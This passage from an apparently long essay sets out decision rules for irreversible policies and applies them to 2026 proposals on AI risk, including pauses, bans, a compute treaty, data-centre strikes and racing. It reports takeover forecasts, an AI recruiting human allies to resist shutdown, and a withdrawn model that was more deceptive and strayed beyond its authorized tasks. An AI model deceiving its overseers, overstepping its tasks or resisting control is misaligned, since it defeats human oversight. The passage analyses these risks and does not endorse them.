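Here p is only the probability that a trend will continue and cause great harm. The example assumes that the measure will work and that nothing milder will.

If the measure has only an even chance of working, a government that cannot learn more should be at least 40% sure the harm is coming before it acts, instead of 20%. If it can find out by waiting, and the delay loss is 0.1, the threshold rises from 67% to 80%. A remedy that may fail is less urgent because delaying it loses less on average.

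Milder measures reduce the harm left for an irreversible one to prevent. Suppose better clinics, or better monitoring of mink farms, would prevent 70 of the 100 units of harm at little cost. The irreversible measure could then prevent only the remaining 30, so the government should be at least 67% sure before accepting a loss of 20, even if waiting would teach it nothing. Indian officials compared compulsory sterilization with famine, when they should have compared it with the result of building clinics like Kerala's in the rest of the country.

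All these thresholds assume that p is well calibrated. Suppose that experts say 90%, and that the delay loss is again 0.1. The expected loss is then 27 from waiting and 20 from acting, so the government should act at once. But if forecasts that these experts put at 90% come true only 60% of the time, the expected loss from waiting falls to 18, and the government should wait. The experts' record changes the decision even though the evidence about the danger is the same.

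Events that forecasters called "sure things" in Philip Tetlock's study happened about 73% of the time, just above the 67% threshold. But a drastic proposal is justified only if both the predicted trend and the predicted harm occur. If each has a 73% chance, the chance of both is about 53%, which is below the threshold, so the government should wait. This correction is rough because Tetlock's questions were not about disasters, but it is better than accepting a 90% estimate from people whose accuracy nobody has measured.

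### Buying time

A government can sometimes pay to keep the harm from getting worse while it learns more. Albert Sabin's proposed stockpile of swine flu vaccine was one such measure, and Sweden's pause in mink breeding was another.

If a holding measure prevents the whole delay loss, it is worth buying at any price below p × d × L, the average cost of the delay. At a probability of 60% and a delay loss of 0.1, that limit is 6. If the measure costs 3, the government pays 3 now and has a 60% chance of paying 20 later, for an average total of 15. Waiting without the measure costs 18 on average, and acting at once costs 20.

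When the delay loss is large, the holding measure also has to be better than acting at once. At a delay loss of 0.5, the average loss from delay is 30, but the government should not pay close to that for a holding measure when the irreversible measure costs only 20. It should pay at most 8, the average saving from not taking an unnecessary measure. Holding measures are therefore most valuable when the irreversible measure is expensive and the forecast is doubtful.

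Trying the measure on a small scale is another way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models how companies adopt AI and shows that a limited trial is better than waiting when the information it yields is worth more than the trial costs. China had such a trial in Yicheng county but kept the national one-child limit anyway.

### Where the model breaks

The example assumes that the government will use what it learns. American states kept passing sterilization laws after geneticists had published calculations against them. For such governments, a year of research only delays the measure by a year. Suppose there is some chance that the evidence will arrive and officials will act on it, and that otherwise they take the measure anyway, a year late. At a probability of 60% and a delay loss of 0.1, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%. The case for waiting therefore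 depends on a study that can settle the question, and on officials saying beforehand which results would make them drop the plan.

The delay loss may also be uncertain. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay sometimes means missing the window to act. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the window closes during the year, after which nothing can prevent the harm, and an 80% chance that the delay loss is 0.1. The threshold then falls from 67% to 45%. A government that used only the most likely delay loss would wait too often.

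A holding measure can become permanent. One that costs 3 a year is cheap for one year, but if the evidence never comes and the government renews it six times, it has spent 21 and still has not decided. Some pauses also become harder to reverse the longer they last. Mink farmers could probably survive one missed breeding season, but after five they would have lost their workers and customers. A stop point requires the government to decide again before that happens, though officials can ignore it.

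Finally, the calculation requires the cost and the harm to be in the same units. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, thinks that a single scale misdescribes the loss of something unique, such as a species, though he does not consider such things infinitely valuable. Forced sterilization raises a similar difficulty. A minister could enter it in the example at 20, but the number would not show that only one group is sterilized, for the benefit of another.

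### When both choices are irreversible

In Arrow and Fisher's valley example, only building is irreversible, since a town that preserves the valley can always build later. In many real decisions, both choices are irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that environmental policy usually involves irreversible losses whether one acts or waits. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on pollution equipment, which is a reason to wait, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so there is also a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it may favour acting too soon or too late. Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain the costs and benefits are and how quickly research will resolve that uncertainty.

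Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this conflict for pollutants that accumulate. Many economists had assumed that governments should keep their options open by cutting emissions more now if they expected better information about climate damage later. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest climate model does not meet the known conditions for that conclusion. Using an existing model of the damage, they found that for most plausible values the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now.

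Nobody can easily take greenhouse gas back out of the air, but if the damage turns out to be serious, governments can respond by cutting emissions much faster. Being unable to undo earlier emissions matters only if they later want to emit less than zero. If the damage turns out to be mild, they cannot recover the money they spent on early cuts. This reasoning depends heavily on the damage rising smoothly. Pindyck stresses that it may instead become catastrophic past a threshold that nobody can locate in advance, in which case faster cuts later might not help.

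Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) also reached a mixed answer in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, for products that may cause damage later. They found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if people are strongly inclined to save more when the future becomes less certain. In the models economists use most, this holds only for people who are less averse to risk than economists usually assume.

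Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, counts both unrecoverable spending and political inflexibility, the difficulty of changing a policy once a government has adopted it, as economic irreversibilities. Sims notes that in earlier work these often outweighed the environmental irreversibility. The one-child policy is an extreme example of political inflexibility. It became harder to reverse every year, partly because an entire bureaucracy depended on it.

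These disputes bear on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before they have proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not put off "cost-effective" measures merely because the science is uncertain. This is correct in the worked example, because full certainty is the right standard only when waiting has no downside. But the declaration doesn't say whether 20%, 50% or 80% certainty is enough, and it leaves open most of the argument, which is about which measures count as "cost-effective".

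Sunstein has criticized stronger versions of the precautionary principle, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that if a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it cannot do anything, because regulating, not regulating and waiting all carry risks. People overlook this when they consider only one of the risks. In India, the principle would have both supported sterilization, because of the risk of famine, and forbidden it, because of the risks of surgery.

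Sunstein still defends a narrower principle for irreversible harm. He contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn", and thinks climate change may justify acting first because delay can itself be irreversible. But he also cites a 2000 estimate by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that postponing emission cuts for ten years would cause a "trivially small" loss. That figure may have been too low, but the loss from delay was the right thing to estimate. When both choices are irreversible, a general appeal to irreversibility cannot decide between them, so it is more useful to have an estimate that can be checked and corrected.

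### Reasons to discount a strong case

A government may have done all this properly and still find the case for drastic action overwhelming. Such a case is probably weaker than it looks, for three general reasons.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value has been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect. Suppose analysts compare three plans that are all in fact worthless. Their estimates are right on average, but each is off by a random amount, typically about one unit. The plan that looks best will then appear to be worth 0.85 units on average. With 30 plans, it will appear to be worth about two units, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

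The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind, and further when the estimate is less reliable. Analysts whose errors are as large as the real differences between plans should halve the winner's apparent lead over the average. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that hardly anyone noticed a similar solution he and his co-authors published a year after Smith and Winkler.

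Smith and Winkler found that the disappointment shrinks as the true gap between the plans grows, so the estimate for a measure far better than the alternatives needs little discount. The curse probably does more harm when people choose which forecasts to heed. Dozens of scientists wrote about population in the 1960s, and the public heard most from Ehrlich, whose forecast was among the most extreme. A minister who responds to the most alarming of many warnings should expect it to be exaggerated, even if experts as a group do not exaggerate.

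The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare it to an auction, where the winner has often overpaid. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if twenty governments can each release particles to cool the planet, the government with the highest opinion of the plan will be the one that does it.

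In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party wants the best for everyone, estimates the value of an action with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and errors are typically about one unit. A single party has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50% with four parties and 97% with twenty. The others can undo a reversible action with some effort or loss, but an irreversible one stands even if only the most optimistic party chose it.

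Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting, or accept a group decision. In their model with five parties, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% if each acts alone to about 3% if they decide by majority vote. The same reasoning applies to vetoes. If any of five countries can block a treaty that would benefit them all, the most pessimistic one may block it by mistake.

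*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people acting without general approval have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a historical objection, the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that such successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons.

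Voting also works only if people make different mistakes. Before the invasion of Iraq, most American intelligence agencies shared a false belief, so a vote among them would have endorsed it. President Ford asked his experts for a show of hands on swine flu and saw no dissent, although at least one of them had doubts. The model supports asking other governments before taking an irreversible step, but not pressing advisers to agree. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar distinction when they advise people to "comply in action, defy in thought".

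The third reason is that the argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only if its reasoning is sound. The actual probability also includes the chance that the reasoning is unsound, multiplied by the probability of disaster in that case. They were concerned with reassuring estimates. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million.

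They add that the same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a 95% probability of great harm, and the probability would be only 10% if the argument were wrong. If the argument has a one in three chance of being wrong, the overall probability is 67%. With a delay loss of 0.1, waiting is then exactly as good as acting, and the government should wait if the chance of a flaw is any greater.

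One in three is far higher than the error rates that Ord and colleagues discuss. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Error rates that low would hardly change a 95% forecast. But retraction catches only the plainest errors, and the arguments behind the seven policies were much weaker than those in an average scientific paper. Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so he put the age of the Earth at only 20 to 40 million years. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was nearly twice as powerful as the top of their predicted range. Among the seven cases, the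 single-gene account of feeblemindedness was an error of theory, and Song's fixed birth rate was an error of model.

Ord and colleagues recommend having others repeat the calculation independently and assigning a "red team" to argue against the main assessment. They also suggest testing the argument on smaller events that have already happened, much as Franklin Zimring checked the superpredator forecast against existing juvenile court figures.

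These three discounts overlap. An exaggerated forecast may stand out because its argument is flawed, and the most optimistic government may act because it believed that forecast. Someone who applies each discount in full may therefore count one mistake three times and reject every warning. The discounts also apply to reassuring arguments. A minister in 1987 who allowed for a flaw in the ozone models would have worried more than the models justified, and measurements would have confirmed that worry within months.

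## Drastic measures proposed because of AI risk

In late 2026, some serious forecasters think superintelligence could arrive within a year, while others do not expect it for decades. Proposed responses range from a pause of a few months to air strikes on data centres.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. On 9 November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that by "takeover" Christiano meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

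Christiano gave numbers a week later in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he puts the risk of a takeover within three years close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. Unlike most of the forecasters behind the seven policies, Christiano said roughly how his odds would change with what people did.

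Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more certain. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They do not say when anyone will build it, so their forecast could remain untested indefinitely. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%.

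The largest regular survey of forecasters gives later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 20%. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047.

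In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, rather than in a sudden leap, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build it.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

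Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasts about AI in mathematics then missed by wider margins. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. A year later, experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium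 Prize problems.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects similar cases. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but he also lists his own misses, and in both of the clear ones he expected slower progress than occurred. He notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far. They underestimated AI's performance in tests much more than its effect on ordinary life.

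Company leaders have tended to err the other way, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 predictions and counts four of the five settled ones as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The predictions are a poor sample because they were chosen for being prominent. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, a small error compared with 28 years.

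*AI 2027*, written by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-documented scenario with specific dates. The group has moved its forecast both earlier and later.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, though the authors' median dates are somewhat later |
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding in 2032, three to five years later than the old one did |
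| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves his own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, not their median. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) attributed the December shift to later dates more to changes in the model than to new evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier because AI agents were improving at coding faster than the forecasters had expected.

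The November revision was mainly a response to new evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

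In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely confirms METR's findings but thinks people are drawing too much from them. METR measured how fast AI is improving at AI research. Its report contains no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Sceptics have long argued that gathering data in other fields will slow it down.

Nearly all the forecasts with known outcomes concern how capable AI will become, which is only the first of the four claims behind a drastic measure. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that even for human-level AI, too few forecasts have known outcomes to measure calibration. In their report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they advise governments to prepare for several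 futures and to set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

### A pause of several months

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano expects the security work to take at least some months, possibly six to 12. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company later found its AI becoming dangerous and slowed down, a thief with the same algorithms could carry on. He admitted that few people share his view. Lifland and his co-authors want a pause across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement.

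A pause like this would be easy to end, because the researchers, chips and existing models would all still be there, but some of its harms would be permanent. If it delayed a medical treatment by a year, some patients would die waiting. A country that paused alone might also lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers would catch up with American ones about six months into an American pause.

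The pause Christiano proposed would last until the security work is finished. Six to 12 months is an estimate, and would be a deadline only if the proposal set a fixed end date. For now, companies seem much more likely not to pause at all than to pause for too long. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, organized an open letter about training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, but no leading company stopped.

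### A ban until certain conditions are met

The same institute published a shorter statement in October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and when the public strongly supported developing it. The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, how much public support would be enough, or how governments would enforce the ban.

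The ban would continue until someone proved that it was no longer needed, which reverses the logic of a stop point. Its supporters would reply that this is appropriate when the danger is extinction. But scientists may never broadly agree about the safety of something nobody has built, and opponents of AI who care mainly about jobs or privacy would have strong reasons to keep the ban. It could therefore stay in force for generations, even though a legislature could repeal it quickly.

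During that time, people would go without whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought. These could be very large, and some would come too late for people now alive. However, most of the loss to society would be a delay, because later generations could still build the technology if they decided it was safe.

### A treaty to limit computing power

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the most detailed proposal for a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic).

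| Training run or equipment | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| More computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

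The main limit, 10²⁴ operations, is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much computation to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run at full capacity for two years to reach the limit. Anyone trying to train a banned model in secret would therefore need far more of them and would be easier to find.

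Chip limits alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site.

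Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would give up useful technology and the American lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because if a developer succeeds, one to ten people might control superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues' draft deliberately keeps some things reversible. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep their chips. Scher and colleagues also considered the alternative of dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to stop a rogue project but would make a mistaken ban much harder to undo.

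The monitoring regime would be harder to end than the limits on training. The treaty is meant to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI to do what people intend), and governments might add conditions about unemployment and the concentration of power. The United States and China must both agree to any decision by the treaty's governing council, so either could keep a limit in place unless the other abandoned the treaty. By the time governments considered lifting it, thousands of inspectors and officials would depend on the regime for their jobs. China's birth planning commission was in a similar position when it rejected a census that made its work look unnecessary.

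The draft contains only one automatic expiry. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Governments could apply the same rule to the whole treaty, with a longer period. The drafters want a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that leaders might later decide a shorter halt was enough, but the voting rule would make that decision difficult to carry out.

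### Strikes and sabotage

In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky argued that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that they should fear a violation of the ban more than a shooting war between countries, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. The MIRI draft is milder in tone. Countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

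Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage might keep countries from building superintelligence even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would know that rivals could sabotage any project that threatened to give it dominance, so none would start one. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not recommending attacks.

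*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a conflict could escalate, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. The victim might need several months to recover from a corrupted training run, but a destroyed data centre would take years to replace, and the people killed in it could not be brought back. The victim might also retaliate, which could lead to an unplanned war.

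The threat can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if countries learned to protect their AI projects from hackers and saboteurs, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. A strike would also be a small preventive war, based on the attacker's own forecast of what a rival's computers were about to produce. If several countries can attack, whether an attack happens depends on the most alarmed one.

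Individuals have also turned to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

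PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had earlier parted ways with a newly hired director of public engagement over clips in which he said on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. Even if the attacker's apparent beliefs were right, killing one executive would almost certainly not have stopped anything, because OpenAI and its competitors would have carried on.

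### Building it first

Some people who take the danger seriously want to develop AI faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must reach superintelligence before China, with a large enough lead to be careful about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should get ahead and limit its rivals' access to chips. An older suggestion, which *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts with its own proposal, is for one developer to use powerful AI to stop everyone else from building it, for example by "melting all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

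Racing to develop advanced AI could be the hardest of these proposals to reverse, although it may not look drastic because companies are already doing it. In the early stages, much of it can be undone. A company can switch off a model or refuse to release it, although it cannot make competitors forget a method they have copied. If the company deploys a superintelligence that then escapes its control, the result may be irreversible.

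Christiano explained in Toronto why a shutdown might fail. He said an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting aims against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). People in the street might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government was abusing its power. If the developer did keep control, the few people in charge might gain so much power that nobody could later take it from them.

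The table shows how hard each proposal would be to undo if the forecast behind it proved wrong. The forecast behind the race is that a careful developer would stay in control.

| Proposal | For individuals | For society | For institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of 6 to 12 months | Low, except for patients who miss an earlier treatment | Low if everyone pauses, moderate if one country loses its lead | Low with a fixed end date |
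| Ban until conditions are met | Moderate, rising the longer it lasts | Moderate, because people could still build the technology later | High, with no end date and no agreed judge |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Moderate, with researchers barred from their field and watched | Moderate, because chips and existing models remain | High, because one country can block any loosening |
| Threat of sabotage, never carried out | Low | Low | Moderate, because rivals keep their attack plans ready |
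| Strike on a data centre | Total for anyone killed | High, and extreme if war follows | High if it sets off a lasting conflict |
| Racing and deploying first | Total for anyone killed | Total if the AI escapes control | Extreme if a few people end up with lasting power |

### Measures taken in 2026

Governments and companies have actually taken far milder measures. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access 19 days later. An executive order that June had asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing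 System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the Anthropic withdrawal and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

The withdrawal was very easy to reverse because Anthropic still had the models and could switch them back on. The licensing system may last longer. Congress did not give it an end date, and *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the testing works. Without that information, outsiders will find it hard to argue that the system has outlived its purpose.

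OpenAI's decision that autumn was even easier to reverse. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI could have released it later if the tests had turned out to be wrong. In November the company released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned.

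## Whether past false alarms count against drastic action on AI

Opponents of a pause or ban on advanced AI often bring up Paul Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. It opens with Ehrlich's line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and says a reader in 2023 might take it for a warning about AI. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compares Ehrlich's forecast of famine with a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade."

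### The analogy with Ehrlich

The critics argue that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are both confident experts who predict catastrophe, name no date on which they would admit they were wrong, and recommend force. Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must survive before a forecaster gives up his reason for expecting it to end. The essay predicts that Yudkowsky will never give up his, and it compares India's sterilizations and China's one-child policy to his proposal to bomb data centres that break a ban.

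Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists other failed predictions. Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The head of the Smithsonian Institution predicted in 1970 that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000. Bailey objects to the 2023 open letter's demand that developers build powerful AI only once they are confident its effects will be good, because he thinks this requires "nearly perfect foresight". He prefers trial and error. Other sceptics add that the case for disaster depends on a long chain of assumptions, and that human extinction has never happened.

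The comparison gets some of the history wrong. India's programme was older than Ehrlich's book, and China's leaders relied on Song Jian rather than Ehrlich. Song's case is the closer precedent for AI, because a few technical specialists had a computer model that the politicians could not check. Bailey's list also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such warnings are right. But the analogy gives governments good reason to ask people who warn about AI for what Ehrlich never supplied, including evidence that nothing milder than force would work.

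### When a failed warning counts

Scott Alexander answers the argument that past false alarms discredit later warnings in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes 100 mg and is fine, so the doctor warns him not to go higher. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that if something is going to happen eventually, a warning that it may happen now is not a failed prediction each time nothing happens.

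This works only if the drug is dangerous at some dose, which is what the patient doubts. Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked when the doctor should conclude that it is harmless, and one suggested a calculation. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen in the next 1,000 days, and every day is equally likely. One quiet day should hardly change your mind, but after 990 the chance that it will happen at all has fallen to about 50%. Another reader said that Fidel Castro's reaching 90 was no reason to think him immortal, but his reaching 150 would have been. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a mortality table for it, so nobody can say by what date AI would have killed us if it were dangerous.

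Ehrlich could have used Alexander's defence for his vaguer warnings, but not for his dated ones. In a passage of *The Population Bomb* reproduced by American Vision, a Christian organization, he wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's", and that governments should plan on the pessimists being right. Yudkowsky's main forecast has not failed, but because it has no date, this is little evidence that it is right. He made a more testable claim when he said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. If they start kindergarten in about 2028, as expected for their age, that will count slightly against him.

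Russell's odds left a one in four chance of survival, so our survival doesn't refute them. But survival was four times as likely if there was no danger as if he was right, so someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 80% sure that there was no danger. Even that overstates the evidence, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. Every extinction forecast that people can look back on has failed, however high the risk was. This doesn't apply to Ehrlich's forecast, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted.

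### No second chance

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet, but says nobody should stake everything on one bet, even a great one. He wants people to treat a technology that might end the world differently from one that might cause a bad accident, though he does not want a world where nobody ever tries to build AI.

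Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, thinks fears of an AI apocalypse come largely from a human habit of seeing patterns and hidden enemies. In *AI Apocalypse Redux*, Shermer (2026) imagines an early human who hears a rustle in the grass. If she mistakes the wind for a predator, she loses almost nothing, but if she mistakes a predator for the wind, she may be eaten. He uses the story to explain why people are too quick to see danger. The story also implies that being too quick is sensible when the response does little harm, which was not true of sterilizing millions of people.

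Ehrlich also warned of irreversible harm. The prologue to his book called for action "before our planet is permanently ruined", including population control for Americans "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". An appeal to a final catastrophe therefore does not help us tell a good warning from a bad one, because it makes the possible loss larger without giving any evidence that the loss is likely.

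### Warnings from the people building it

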